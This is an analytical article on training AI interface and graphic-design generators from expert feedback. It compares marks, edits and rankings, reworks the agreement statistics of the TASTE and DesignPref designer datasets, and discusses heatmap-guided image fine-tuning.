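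The version trained on marks had the highest rating, slightly above the version trained on edits, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both did better than the untuned model. The versions trained on comments and rankings did no better than the untuned model. The rankings version had the lowest rating, but any drops below the untuned model were small and not significant.

Wu and colleagues attribute the result to quantity, with nearly three times as many marked screens making up for less reliable labels. The surplus of agreeing pairs in the table fits this explanation, as it puts the four kinds of feedback in the same order as the ratings did. Multiplying the number of pairs by the square of kappa discounts noisy labels more heavily and puts edits slightly ahead of marks (17 against 13), but still leaves comments at 3 and rankings near zero.

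The version tuned with UIClip alone also improved on the untuned model, without any input from designers. UIClip had learned from pages with deliberately introduced faults, and it helped the generator avoid the obvious ones. The reward model trained on rankings began as UIClip and continued to train on UIClip's labels half the time, yet its generator ended up no better than the untuned one. The noisy rankings seem to have cancelled the improvement that UIClip produced on its own.

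In the second comparison, the researchers used the reward model based on marks to train two more generators, Qwen2.5-Coder 3B and the newer Qwen3-Coder 30B. All three tuned generators beat their untuned versions by a statistically significant amount. The tuned Qwen3-Coder came first overall, and judges preferred it to OpenAI's GPT-5 by a significant margin.

However, the untuned Qwen3-Coder beat the tuned Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. The two are almost the same size, so moving to a newer model improved the designs more than tuning the older one on feedback did. Feedback on the old model's screens still improved the new model, so a developer may not need to hire the designers again every time a better generator comes out.

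### How far to trust the comparison

The judges in both comparisons were the same six members of the research team who had measured agreement. They did not know which model had made which screen, so that knowledge could not bias them. However, they had disagreed with the designers' rankings about half the time, and they then did not like the designs of a generator trained on those rankings. That would happen if the rankings were random, or if the designers had consistent preferences that the researchers did not share. Showing the final designs to the 21 designers, or to others like them, would have helped to separate these explanations.

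The improvement might also have seemed smaller to designers or users outside Apple, whose tastes may differ. The designers in the study and most of the research team worked at Apple, and the generator was prompted to make a page resembling an award-winning iOS app.

The first comparison had only 405 choices across 15 pairings of models, or 27 per pairing, so each win rate has a margin of error of about 19 points either way. The Elo ratings are more reliable because they pool each model's results against all its opponents, about 135 choices. But Wu and colleagues tested each difference only in the direction in which it came out, which doubles the false-positive rate at the usual 5% threshold to 10% per pairing. The large differences can remain significant in a two-sided test, but a borderline one might not.

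Each kind of feedback also produced just one tuned generator. Training involves random choices, so a second run on the same 64 edits could have scored somewhat higher or lower. The finding that marks and edits beat rankings seems fairly solid because the agreement test supports it. Which of the two works better is close to a guess, and the answer could easily change if designers had 40 hours for each method instead of under four.

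All three generators belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this may overstate how well the method carries over to other models. But when they inspected the generators' screens, they found them quite different from one another.

The comparison with GPT-5 dates from 2025, the year OpenAI released that model. The February 2026 version of the paper includes no newer proprietary model, so it gives no reason to think that a tuned open model of this size would beat today's best. The test also suited the tuned generators because they, unlike GPT-5, had trained on prompts written to the same template as the test prompts. All models had a limit of 4,096 tokens (pieces of text) per answer, so GPT-5 had less room for the page if its reasoning counted towards the limit. The judges saw only a screenshot of the first screen, so a page with a beautiful header and unusable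 navigation could have won.

### Why an edit can teach what a ranking cannot

When designers rank a pair, they choose between two outputs the generator has already made. Suppose the generator produces a good layout for a certain kind of screen once in a thousand attempts. About 0.2% of pairs will include that layout. Designers could rank pairs all day without seeing it, and the model would then learn only which of its ordinary layouts they prefer. By editing an output, a designer can create the good layout directly.

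Edits also handle differences of opinion better. Wu and colleagues give the example of a checkout screen on which the total cost is hard to find. One designer might highlight the total with colour, and another might move it to a clear area. If both designers ranked these two solutions, they could rank them in opposite orders, and the labels would cancel out. Recorded as edits, the solutions produce two pairs that do not conflict, because each solution is better than the original. A reward model can learn to score both highly without having to learn which is better.

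The Apple study tests only part of this advantage. The reward model saw designs that the generator would not have produced, but the generator learned only from its own pages, by moving towards the best of 32. A layout that it produces once in a thousand attempts would appear among the 32 pages for about 3% of the descriptions, or some 365 of the 11,600, which may be enough to learn from. A layout that it never produces would not appear, however highly the reward model might have scored it.

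The generator's own model produced the improved versions of the marked screens after being prompted with a designer's remarks, and those versions led to the best result. So a model may be capable of better designs than it usually produces, and an expert's criticism can be enough to elicit them. Edits should have the clearest advantage where the model cannot make the correction even after someone has explained it.

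Written text avoids the file-format problem because an edited passage is already in the form a language model produces. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), professional writers made more than 8,000 small edits to passages by GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. When writers ranked different versions, they consistently put those edited by other writers first, those edited by a language model second, and unedited ones last. The Apple figures are similar, in that judges favoured designers' own edits more reliably than a language model's attempts to carry out the designers' comments.

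*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) uses 1,282 edited passages to train reward models for writing quality, treating the edited version as preferred. Each passage also has a score from 1 to 10 before and after editing. Preference pairs alone give the same weight to replacing a cliché as to greatly improving a weak paragraph, but the scores allow a reward model to learn how much each edit improved the passage.

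The rule that an edited version is better than the original is still an assumption. In the Apple study, judges chose the original over the designer's edit in 24% of cases. Some of those edits may have been unfinished after three and a half minutes, and others may have been a matter of taste. A developer could ask a second expert to confirm each edit by comparing it with the original, which took 12 seconds in that study.

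### Using the location of a mark

In the Apple study, the position of a mark helped the language model find the right piece of code but was not used after that. The reward model received two whole screenshots, with no indication of where they differed in quality. Researchers working on image generators have found ways to keep the location.

Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, collected marks on about 18,000 pictures from the Pick-a-Pic dataset. The paper does not describe the annotators as professionals, and most people could see the faults, such as hands with too many fingers. Annotators placed points on anything implausible and on anything that did not match the request. Each point stood for a disc with a radius of one twentieth of the picture's height. They also marked the words in the request that the picture had got wrong, and gave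 each picture four scores from 1 to 5.

Three annotators worked on each picture. Liang and colleagues averaged their discs into a heatmap, in which the regions that all three marked are brightest. Averaging is a convenient way to combine conflicting annotations because it doesn't require choosing between them. The researchers then trained a network to predict the heatmaps, words and scores for new pictures. The correlation between predicted and actual heatmaps was 0.56 for implausible regions but only 0.21 for mismatches with the request. Mismatches are harder partly because a missing object has no location, so annotators had no obvious place to put the point.

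The same tests included PickScore, a reward model trained on Pick-a-Pic users' choices between whole pictures. Its correlation with the annotators' plausibility scores was 0.01, compared with 0.69 for the new network. PickScore may still predict overall preferences well, but training on hundreds of thousands of them gave it almost no ability to detect visible faults, which are often the reason for hiring an expert in a specialised field.

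Liang and colleagues had Muse, an image model from Google, make eight pictures for each of 12,564 requests. For each request, they kept the picture with the highest predicted plausibility if it passed a threshold, then fine-tuned Muse on the kept pictures. Six people compared the old and new versions on 100 fresh requests and judged the new version better in 52% of cases, about the same in 31% and worse in 17%. The fine-tuning used only the plausibility score. The researchers used the heatmaps only to repaint faulty regions in individual pictures.

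Heatmaps entered the training itself in *Focus-N-Fix* (Xing, Saha and colleagues, 2025). The original generator and the one in training each make a picture from the same request and the same starting noise. A heatmap predictor, such as Liang and colleagues' network, finds the faulty region in the original picture. Training then maximises

reward of the new picture − β × (size of the change outside the faulty region).

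The penalty applies only to changes outside the region, and β controls its strength. Inside the region, the generator can make any change that raises the reward. After training, the generator works as usual and needs no heatmap.

Unlike the KL penalty, this one treats a faulty hand differently from a good face. Xing and colleagues compare their method with one that passes the reward's gradient into the generator without this restriction. In one example, where the prompt asked for a stop sign in the middle of nowhere, the unrestricted version produced an entirely different picture. They report that their method fixed faults with little or no harm to other qualities. It should also make reward over-optimisation less likely, since the generator cannot raise its score by changing the whole scene.

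This would suit fields in which most of an output is right and one detail is dangerously wrong. The obstacle is training the heatmap predictor, because Liang and colleagues used 16,000 marked pictures and an expert panel may manage only a few hundred. Xing and colleagues offer a less demanding method for reward models that return only a score. They trace which pixels most influenced the score and treat those as the faulty region, which they did with classifiers for sexual and violent content. But the region shows what the reward model reacted to, so if the model has learned the wrong cue, the method will pick out the wrong region. A few dozen regions marked by experts would be enough to check for that before training starts.

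## Splitting a judgement into criteria and testing the labels

One poster can have better lettering than another but worse colours. If a designer only gives an overall verdict, a reward model trained on it gets no information about which difference decided it. Separate verdicts on lettering, colour and layout would provide more information, if designers agree on them often enough for a model to learn from them. *TASTE*, a set of designers' comparisons published in May 2026, can be used to check whether they do for nine criteria.

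### Nine criteria and two groups of designers

Four image generators (FLUX.2 max, GPT Image 1.5, Nano Banana 2 and Seedream 5.0 Lite) each made one design, such as a logo, a flyer or a social media graphic, for every prompt. Ten professional designers from Contra, an online network of creative freelancers, judged the results blind. They had 4 to 10 years of experience and lived in eight countries.

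The researchers divided the designers at random into two groups of five. Every prompt stated the purpose and audience of the design. The first group's prompts then described a style, and the second group's described a layout and its elements.

Both groups judged overall preference and typography. The style group also judged mood and tone, visual hierarchy (whether the important things stand out first) and colour harmony. The layout group also judged colour accuracy and spatial accuracy. For typography, the style group looked at craft, such as the choice and spacing of fonts, while the layout group checked whether the design contained the requested words, correctly spelled.

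The paper says these criteria came from pilot interviews with designers, not from its authors. But the designers were probably not the only source, because the paper also says the two companies behind the dataset decided on the final structure together, drawing partly on earlier research by one of them.

Each criterion had its own 80 prompts. A designer read the prompt, saw two of the four designs at a time, and clicked "I prefer left" or "I prefer right". Six choices covered every pair, and the researchers converted them into a ranking by fitting a Bradley-Terry model for each designer and prompt.

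TASTE's designers could not declare a tie. In *Design Anything, Design at Scale* (2026), twelve designers compared sets of designs from several AI systems and had that option. In the closest match-up against a rival system, they chose one side 51% of the time, the other 37%, and neither 12%. If TASTE's designers chose more or less at random when they would have declared a tie, those labels lower the measured agreement and give a model nothing to learn.

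The rankings are also suspiciously consistent. A designer who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has contradicted themselves, and the paper reports that none of its 3,600 sets of six choices contains such a contradiction. Random choices would avoid contradictions in only 37.5% of sets, and even careful people sometimes contradict themselves when the designs are close.

The software may explain the absence of contradictions. Contra's *Methodology* describes its public comparison site, where four models compete in a six-round tournament that always produces a strict order from first to fourth. In its worked example, one pair meets twice and another never meets, so some contradictions could not be detected. The TASTE paper does not say that it used this format, but it says that designers continued choosing "until their ranking was settled". If the format was similar, the absence of contradictions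 is not evidence that the designers were consistent.

### What the comparisons cost

Designers in the style group worked for about 16 hours each and those in the layout group for about 13, a total of 145 hours. Their flat fee averaged about $90 an hour. The paper doesn't report total pay, but these figures imply about $13,000 for 21,600 comparisons (9 criteria × 80 prompts × 5 designers × 6 pairs). That is 60 cents and 24 seconds per comparison, including time spent reading prompts and learning the task. The pay estimate excludes image generation, software and whatever Contra charged for running the study.

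This is cheap for expert work, at least next to GDPval's hour-long comparisons. But the price of a single choice is a little misleading, because the researchers use the vote of all five designers as the correct answer for a pair, which costs about $3 in total.

### Three tests for a signal

Before training anything, the researchers tested whether the designers agreed with each other more than ten people clicking at random would, because random clicks would have produced a dataset of the same size and format.

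The first test averages Kendall's tau over the ten possible pairs of the five designers for each prompt. The second measures the size of the majority, as the winning side's share of the five votes averaged over the six pairs of designs. The third checks for cycles in the majority vote, where most designers prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. A cycle can arise even when every individual ranking is consistent.

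Suppose five designers rank four posters, A to D. The table gives three invented panels, with each ranking written from best to worst.

| Rankings | Mean tau | Mean majority | Cycle in the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD, ABCD, ABDC, BACD, ACBD | 0.60 | 0.90 | No |
| ABCD, ABCD, BCAD, BCAD, CABD | 0.47 | 0.83 | Yes |
| ABCD, ABCD, ABCD, DCBA, DCBA | −0.20 | 0.60 | No |

Everyone in the first panel ranks the items in roughly the same order, so both measures of agreement are high and there is no cycle. In the second panel, everyone puts D last, so agreement is still fairly high, but three camps disagree about the rest. A beats B by three votes to two, B beats C by four to one, and C beats A by three to two. Only the third test detects this cycle. The last panel has two camps with opposite tastes, so tau is below zero and every majority is as small as possible.

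The first two tests overlap more than the paper suggests. A unanimous vote on a pair of designs adds 1 to the average tau. A four-to-one vote adds 0.2, because six of the ten pairs of designers agree and four don't, and a three-to-two vote adds −0.2. Both tests therefore use the same vote counts and differ only in how much weight they give to unanimity.

With random rankings, the mean tau would be 0 and 21.1% of prompts would have a cycle. The mean majority would be 0.6875, since at least three of five random votes always agree. The paper's summary of the chance values gives 0.625, but its appendix shows that this is the probability of a three-to-two vote. The error makes the designers' mean majority, 0.723 to 0.767 depending on the criterion, look much further above chance than it is.

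Even so, every criterion passes. The weakest, colour harmony, has a mean tau of 0.103. If the designers had ranked at random, the standard error of an average over 80 prompts would be about 0.017, so 0.103 is about six standard errors above zero. The designers do share some taste, but a test against random ranking cannot show whether they share enough to train a model well.

Cycles occurred in 6% to 15% of prompts, depending on the criterion. All nine rates were below the random rate, four of them significantly. The paper concludes that the designers shared a weak common order and did not split into camps. That conclusion is too strong, because low cycle rates can't rule out two camps. When five designers form two camps, one camp has at least three members and its ranking decides every vote, so there can be no cycle, as in the last panel of the table. Low cycle rates do count against three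 or more camps.

Checking which designers agree with each other could show whether they fall into two camps. The researchers computed agreement for every pair of designers, but they mainly report each designer's average agreement with the other four. For all five criteria in the style group, the pair that disagreed most included the same designer. One designer in the layout group was likewise in the pair that disagreed most for three of four criteria. Each of these designers may have been careless or may have had a distinct but consistent taste. Having the designers repeat some comparisons would have helped distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports no repeated judgements.

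### Where the designers agreed

Since the rankings have no ties, the share of pairs on which two designers make the same choice is (tau + 1) / 2. The table includes three older datasets, which the researchers cut down to the same size of four items and five judges.

| What people judged | Mean tau | Two judges choose alike |
|---|---|---|
| Style group: overall preference | 0.159 | 58% |
| Style group: mood and tone | 0.147 | 57% |
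| Style group: visual hierarchy | 0.128 | 56% |
| Style group: typography (craft) | 0.119 | 56% |
| Style group: colour harmony | 0.103 | 55% |
| Layout group: typography (requested words) | 0.224 | 61% |
| Layout group: spatial accuracy | 0.182 | 59% |
| Layout group: overall preference | 0.163 | 58% |
| Layout group: colour accuracy | 0.144 | 57% |
| Kinds of sushi | 0.144 | 57% |
| Popular films | 0.216 | 61% |
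| Images in the Human Preference Dataset v2 | 0.302 | 65% |

These figures are low. Two designers agree on which design they prefer overall about as often as two strangers agree on which sushi they prefer. On colour harmony, the designers' kappa is about 0.10, since tau equals kappa when chance agreement is 50%.

Splitting the judgement into criteria generally did not make it more reliable. On style, the designers agreed less about each of the four criteria than about the design as a whole. Among the layout criteria, only spatial accuracy and the requested words had more agreement than overall preference, probably because a designer can check a misplaced logo or a missing word against the prompt. Colour harmony has no such reference, so if all four designs have pleasant colours, a forced ranking is mostly noise, whereas an overall judgement can draw on whichever difference is large.

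The two overall figures, 0.159 and 0.163, are almost the same, so neither group is likely to have been simply more agreeable than the other. That makes comparisons between the groups' criteria more credible. Each average has a standard error of about 0.02, so small gaps mean little. The difference between 0.103 and 0.224 is large enough to take seriously, but the order of the criteria in between could easily change with another 80 prompts.

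A checkable question doesn't guarantee agreement either. For the 160 prompts on overall preference, the designers also marked whether each design had no hallucination, a minor one or a major one. A major hallucination was anything unrelated to the prompt, and a minor one was related to the prompt's intention but departed from it. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.141 in the style group and 0.165 in the layout group, slightly lower than the values for the same designers' rankings. One designer marked major hallucinations in 3% of the designs, and another did so in 26%. Most disagreements were between "none" and "minor", and the researchers suggest defining that boundary more tightly.

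The lay annotators of the Human Preference Dataset v2 agreed more often than TASTE's designers did, but this doesn't show that they are better judges. TASTE's four generators were all released between December 2025 and February 2026, and they may be closer in quality to one another than the older models in that dataset were. A fair comparison would require both groups to judge the same designs.

Because TASTE uses different prompts for each criterion, it cannot test the premise it was built on, that one overall verdict hides several partly independent judgements. A test would need verdicts on at least two criteria for the same design, and no design in TASTE has them. It is therefore impossible to tell whether the designs that won on colour lost on typography, which criterion most affects overall preference, or whether designers form one impression and repeat it under every heading.

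Using separate prompts for each criterion kept designers from carrying a verdict on one criterion over to the next. The researchers could also have prevented this carry-over by using the same 80 prompts for every criterion and assigning different designers to each, with the same number of comparisons.

### Existing scorers and AI judges

The researchers tested nine existing systems on all 4,320 pairs of designs. Six were open models that read text and images and were prompted to act as judges. Three were dedicated scorers: HPSv2.1, a reward model trained on more than 640,000 human comparisons of generated images; PickScore; and LAION-Aesthetic-V2, which rates an image's appearance without reading the prompt. Each system had to predict which design most of the five designers chose, and random guessing would score 0.5.

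HPSv2.1 scored highest, at 0.543, the AI judges ranged from 0.509 to 0.539, and LAION-Aesthetic-V2 was at chance with 0.499. With this many pairs, each figure has a margin of error of at least 0.015, so the ranking of the better systems is uncertain. The scores do show that hundreds of thousands of laypeople's preferences for pictures contain little information about designers' preferences for designs.

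Results for single criteria are noisier, at about 4.5 points either way. LAION-Aesthetic-V2 scored 0.411 on whether the requested words appeared correctly, significantly worse than guessing. It isn't given the prompt, so it may score attractive images highly even when their text is wrong. The best system on that criterion was an AI judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, with 0.571. This is surprisingly poor, because the task is largely to read the words in an image and check them against a request, and designers agreed more on this criterion than on any other.

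The AI judges received the designers' prompt, the name of the criterion and a short explanation of it. The researchers showed them every pair twice, swapping the order of the images the second time. If a judge picked the same position both times, it had picked each design once, so the researchers counted half a point.

The smallest Qwen3-VL model, with 4 billion parameters, gave contradictory answers on 77.5% of pairs and matched the designers on 63.0% of the rest. The largest, with about 33 billion, gave contradictory answers less often, on 46.3% of pairs, but matched the designers on only 56.7% of the rest. Counting each contradiction as half a match, both scored about 0.53 (for the smaller one, 0.775 × 0.5 + 0.225 × 0.63).

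The paper describes this as a trade-off and says that the judges detect the differences better than their scores suggest. A simpler possibility is that a judge is right more often when it commits to a verdict only on pairs with an obvious difference than when it also commits on difficult ones. Comparing the two models on the pairs where both were consistent would distinguish between these explanations.

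All six AI judges were open models with at most about 33 billion parameters, so the results don't show how well the strongest proprietary models would perform as judges. A company would be more likely to use those models for such work in 2026.

An, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Graphic Design Aesthetics?*, test AI judges using a finer division into four dimensions and twelve indicators. The judges must also find the region of the design that has the problem, which makes it easier to check whether a correct verdict was reached for the right reason. But to produce training labels at scale, the researchers used a model guided by humans, so most of those labels are not direct expert verdicts.

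### A small model trained on the comparisons

The researchers then trained their own predictor. It used an existing network, which they left unchanged, to turn the prompt and the images into lists of numbers. For each criterion, they trained a small network that took these numbers as input, using a Bradley-Terry loss that gave more weight to pairs on which the designers agreed.

Their first version scored each design separately and compared the two scores, as ordinary reward models do. It reached 0.583, and changing its size or training settings made almost no difference. The second version took both designs and the differences between them as input, and reached 0.611. The researchers argue that some decisions depend on a direct comparison, such as when only one design has legible text.

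The second version can't be used directly for reward-weighted fine-tuning, which needs a score for a single output, because this network only compares two. Its structure also allows the result to change when the images swap places, and allows it to rank A above B, B above C and C above A. It could still label preference pairs for DPO. The paper suggests such uses but does not train a generator, so TASTE gives no evidence that the designers' comparisons improve generated designs.

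The figure of 0.611 also calls for caution. It is a validation score, meaning that the researchers used the same pairs to choose between versions of the network and to report the accuracy of the one they chose. They report no result on a separate test set and do not describe how they divided the data. If a fifth of the pairs went into validation, the margin of error would be more than three points either way, which exceeds the 2.8-point gain over the first version. Adding the criterion to the prompt lowered the score from 0.611 to 0.586, and adapting the underlying network lowered it to 0.528, although both changes should have been harmless or helpful.

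The division also matters because the six pairs for a prompt come from the same four designs. If some of those pairs were in the training data and others in the validation data, the network could have inferred that A beats C from having seen A beat B and B beat C. Keeping all pairs for a prompt in the same set would prevent this.

Even then, the network might learn to recognise the generators. Only four models made the designs, and if designers usually preferred one of them, a network that had learned its visual style would beat chance without having learned anything about typography. The obvious baseline to compare with 0.611 would always pick the generator with the better record, but the paper doesn't include one.

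### How well would a designer do?

When a panel's members disagree, a model's accuracy against their judgements is hard to interpret without a human score for comparison. The paper reports a human score of 0.741, which it describes as one designer's accuracy against the majority of the other four. By this measure, the trained model's accuracy of 0.611 is roughly halfway between chance and human accuracy.

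To get 0.741, the researchers divide the number of votes on the larger side by five. This gives 1 for a unanimous vote, 0.8 for four to one and 0.6 for three to two. The designers were unanimous on 17.3% of pairs, split four to one on 36.1% and three to two on 46.6%, so the average is

0.173 × 1 + 0.361 × 0.8 + 0.466 × 0.6 = 0.741.

The formula counts each designer's own vote in the majority they are supposed to predict. This inflates the score most when the vote is close. Five people voting by coin toss would score 0.6875, even though their votes are random.

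A strict count, which the paper does not contain, compares each designer only with the other four and gives half a point when those four are tied. After a unanimous vote, all five designers match the others, for an average of 1. After a four-to-one vote, the four match and the fifth does not, which gives 0.8. After a three-to-two vote, each of the three faces a two-two tie among the others and earns 0.5, while each of the two faces a majority of three to one against them and earns nothing. The average there is 0.3, half of what the paper's formula allows. The total becomes

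0.173 × 1 + 0.361 × 0.8 + 0.466 × 0.3 = 0.60.

For coin-tossers the same count gives exactly 0.50, as it should.

The model's task was slightly different because it had to match the majority of all five designers. The fair comparison is with a sixth designer who did not vote. The paper did not test one, so the fourth column of the table gives estimates based on its figures. If each pair has its own probability that a designer prefers the first image, and designers choose independently, the three reported shares limit the sixth designer's expected accuracy to a narrow range.

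| Vote of the five | Share of pairs | Paper's human figure | Sixth designer, estimated | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five to none | 17.3% | 1.00 | 0.73–0.74 | 0.653 |
| Four to one | 36.1% | 0.80 | 0.63–0.65 | 0.600 |
| Three to two | 46.6% | 0.60 | 0.55–0.57 | 0.602 |
| All pairs | 100% | 0.741 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.611 |

If the model also scores 0.611 on new prompts, it predicts the panel's judgements about as well as another designer would. The best existing scorer, at 0.543, would then be about 7 points behind a designer, while the paper's figure implies a gap of 20.

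The model, however, is almost as accurate on contested pairs as on unanimous ones. A designer would do clearly better on unanimous pairs, because unanimity usually means that one design really is better. The paper describes the model's result as surprising and suggests that the network has learned a more confident rule. Chance could also explain much of the result, because the validation data contain so few unanimous pairs. If the pattern is real, the model misses faults that every designer on the panel noticed, which are the faults a company would most want it to catch.

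A model could score above both 0.60 and 0.62. Each designer has personal habits that others do not share, but a model trained on many designers can learn what they have in common and so predict the majority better than any one of them. The paper proposes a ceiling of 0.767, which assumes that a model predicts the clear votes perfectly and guesses at random on the three-to-two ones. But the paper's own model scored 0.602 on the three-to-two votes, so random guessing is not the limit there.

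### The companies behind the dataset

Three of the paper's five authors work at Lica World and two at Contra. One of the three, Purvanshi Mehta, co-founded Lica to build an AI graphic designer, according to Entrepreneur's *Beyond Prompts*. South Park Commons, an investor, describes the company in *Lica* as building a base for training and evaluating AI models for design. Contra offers AI developers training data and evaluations from the creative professionals in its network. For TASTE, Contra recruited the designers and ran the comparisons, and the prompts came from a dataset Lica had built.

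Both companies benefit from the findings that existing scorers fail on design and that designers' labels help. An inflated human figure also benefits them, since it makes designers look more consistent and suggests that more designer labels would bring large gains. But it also makes the companies' own model look worse, so a mistake is at least as likely an explanation as self-interest.

The researchers promise to release the individual comparisons once a journal or conference accepts the paper. Anyone could then recompute the human figure, check whether the designers fall into two camps, and retrain the small model, holding back whole prompts for testing.

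## Learning from experts who disagree or cannot state their rules

The designers in TASTE agreed only weakly in their rankings, and the paper reports no repeated judgements that might show why they differed. A developer training on such labels needs to know the reason, because careless clicks, vague questions and real differences in taste need different remedies.

### Four causes of disagreement

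Experts can judge the same output differently because someone made an error, the question was unclear, their tastes differ, or one person's judgement changed over time. The vote count alone doesn't show which of these happened, so the developer has to collect more information.

| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Show judges their own verdicts and reasons again | They withdraw the verdict |
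| Unclear question | Reword the question and ask similar judges | They agree more often, and on what the developer meant to ask |
| Differing taste | Repeat some pairs with every judge | Judges repeat their own choices but still differ from one another |
| Change over time | Repeat pairs after a day and after some months | Judges repeat their choices after a day but not after months |

Showing judges the same pairs twice is probably the most useful test of whether they disagree only because of noise. If they all had the same tendencies and disagreed only through noise, they would contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other. Two designers who agree on 62% of pairs would repeat 62% of their own choices. If they repeat 90%, most of their disagreement comes from lasting differences between them.

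*VarErr NLI* (2024) looks for labelling errors in a task where annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another. Four annotators gave labels with explanations, then read everyone's explanations in a second round and said which ones made sense. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still stood by their explanation. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses the same second round to count how often annotators reject their own reasoning, separately from how often they differ from others. The second round misses any mistake that a person makes twice, and a colleague's explanation may persuade someone to abandon a good answer.

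Comparing judges of different skill also helps. *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (2022) distinguishes items on which skilled annotators make fewer errors from ambiguous items, on which everyone is equally prone to error. Hiring more senior experts will not help with the ambiguous items.

Higher agreement after rewording a question doesn't by itself show that the new question is the right one. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a model rewrite the parts of a scoring guide on which five AI judges disagreed most. On a set of machine-written summaries, agreement (alpha) between the judges rose by 0.069, but their scores came no closer to those of human annotators. Human experts might respond differently to clearer instructions.

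Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, categorised the causes of disagreement between general annotators who compared chatbot answers in two large datasets. Preferences about length played a part in 38% of the sampled disagreements in one dataset and 44% in the other. Underspecified requests played a part in 20% and 22%, and mistakes in an answer, which annotators may have missed or weighed differently, in 14% and 24%. The categories overlap, and the researchers assigned them by examining the examples, so the figures don't measure how many annotators would have chosen differently on another day.

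### Twenty designers and the same 600 pairs

For *DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, November 2025), 20 designers judged the same 600 pairs of mobile app screens. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had generated the screens, four for each of 100 descriptions. Each designer had at least one year of professional experience and earned $15.55 an hour. For each pair, they chose one screen and said whether it was better or much better than the other. They could not declare a tie.

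Two designers picked the same winner 62.4% of the time on average. To correct this for chance, we need the overall vote shares. Screen A received 48.79% of the votes and screen B 51.21%, so two votes drawn at random would match with probability

0.4879² + 0.5121² = 0.5003.

The expected disagreement is therefore 0.4997. The observed disagreement is 1 − 0.624 = 0.376, which gives

alpha = 1 − 0.376 / 0.4997 = 0.248.

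The designers' average Cohen's kappa is also 0.248. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) explains that, with a fixed number of judges and no missing labels, alpha and kappa differ only by a small-sample correction. That correction is negligible with 12,000 labels, so the matching kappa isn't a second piece of evidence.

The 62.4% agreement is what a split of about 15 to 5 on every pair would produce, but the actual splits varied. The designers were nearly unanimous on some pairs and split 11 to 9 or closer on 106 of the 600. Random choices would have produced about 300 splits that close, so the designers' preferences clearly had something in common. The paper also reports a disagreement rate of 96% or more for 28.5% of comparisons. This figure makes sense if 96% is relative to the maximum possible disagreement, a 10–10 split, in which case it refers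 to splits of 12 to 8 or closer. It can't be the share of designer pairs who disagreed, because even a 10–10 split brings that share to only 53%.

The designers were told to choose "based on your personal preferences", which invited differences in taste. They also finished 600 comparisons in about 90 minutes, or nine seconds each, so some of the disagreement is probably noise. Each designer labelled a pair only once, so the main dataset cannot separate differences in taste from noise.

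In a follow-up, thirteen of the designers returned to the 106 closest pairs and wrote 1,378 reasons for their choices. They disagreed about how much to put on a screen, light or dark colours, decorative pictures, and whether one main button should dominate. These look like real differences in taste. However, the software showed the designers their earlier choices, and although they could change them, some may simply have defended them.

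### One designer's labels against everyone's

Peng, Bigham and Wu then trained UIClip, the network that scores interface screenshots, to predict which screen a given designer would choose. They trained 20 models, each on one designer's 360 labels, and compared them with models trained on everyone's labels. For each designer, they tested the models on 120 pairs left out of training.

| Model | Training labels | Accuracy |
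|---|---|---|
| UIClip without further training | 0 | 55.07% |
| Pooled | 360 | 56.73% |
| Pooled | 7,200 | 57.45% |
| One per designer, ignoring strength of preference | 360 each | 57.24% |
| One per designer, using strength of preference | 360 each | 60.16% |

The one-designer models did best despite being trained on a twentieth of the labels, which the paper presents as evidence for personalisation. But the 7,200 pooled labels cover the same 360 pairs, each labelled 20 times, so the larger set added more opinions but no new screens. The pooled model with 360 labels was at a disadvantage because a random twentieth of the labels covers only about 230 different pairs, fewer than each one-designer model was trained on.

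The differences are also small. Even if all 2,400 test labels were independent, each accuracy would have a margin of error of about two points, and the real margin is larger because the designers judged the same pairs. To account for preference strength, the training loss targeted a score gap only 1.1 times as large when a designer had marked a screen as much better. It is hard to see why so small a change would raise accuracy by almost three points, as it apparently did. If chance contributed to that gain, it could also have contributed to the similar gain over the pooled model.

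Two designers agree 62.4% of the time, and none of the models predicted a designer's choice that accurately. Most of the difficulty seems to come from judging unfamiliar screens. The best pooled model also predicted the exact answer on the four-point scale more often, at 41.23% against 34.37%, although designers used that scale very differently. One designer answered "much better" or "much worse" in 0.17% of cases and another in 93.67%.

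### A new user as a mixture of earlier designers

In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (April 2026), Peng, Das and colleagues tried to learn a new person's taste from eight choices. The paper describes its dataset as new, with 20 designers, 600 pairs and a kappa of 0.25. It is almost certainly the DesignPref dataset, because the agreement figures match to the third decimal and both datasets have 106 contested pairs and 1,378 written reasons. Its low agreement therefore does not independently confirm the earlier result. A revised version of the paper describes the participants more modestly, as users with a certain level of design knowledge.

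The method represents a new user as a mixture of the earlier designers. It starts by giving every designer equal weight, then raises the weight of those who would probably have made the same choices as the user. Suppose one of two earlier designers has an 80% chance of choosing A and the other has a 40% chance. If the user chooses A, the first designer's weight rises from one half to two thirds. The method picks the questions whose answers should narrow the weights most, so it avoids pairs on which all the designers would agree.

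To predict a choice between two new screens, the method finds the 100 most similar labelled pairs. It then averages the earlier designers' verdicts on those pairs, giving more weight to more similar pairs and designers.

The researchers tested this by treating each of the 20 designers in turn as the new user. Accuracy was about 61% before the method used any of that person's choices, and about 62% after it used eight. Untrained UIClip scored 56.5%, so most of the improvement came from other designers' verdicts on similar screens. This suggests that pooled labels are more useful than DesignPref indicated, though the two papers' accuracies are not exactly comparable.

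An online test with 12 new designers gave a more encouraging result. Each designer wrote a description of their taste and made eight choices. GPT-5.2 then used the description to generate 16 screens for each of 20 requests. One system picked a screen with the help of the eight choices, and an AI judge picked one from the written description. The system that used the choices won 60.35% of all its comparisons, compared with 50.9% for the AI judge.

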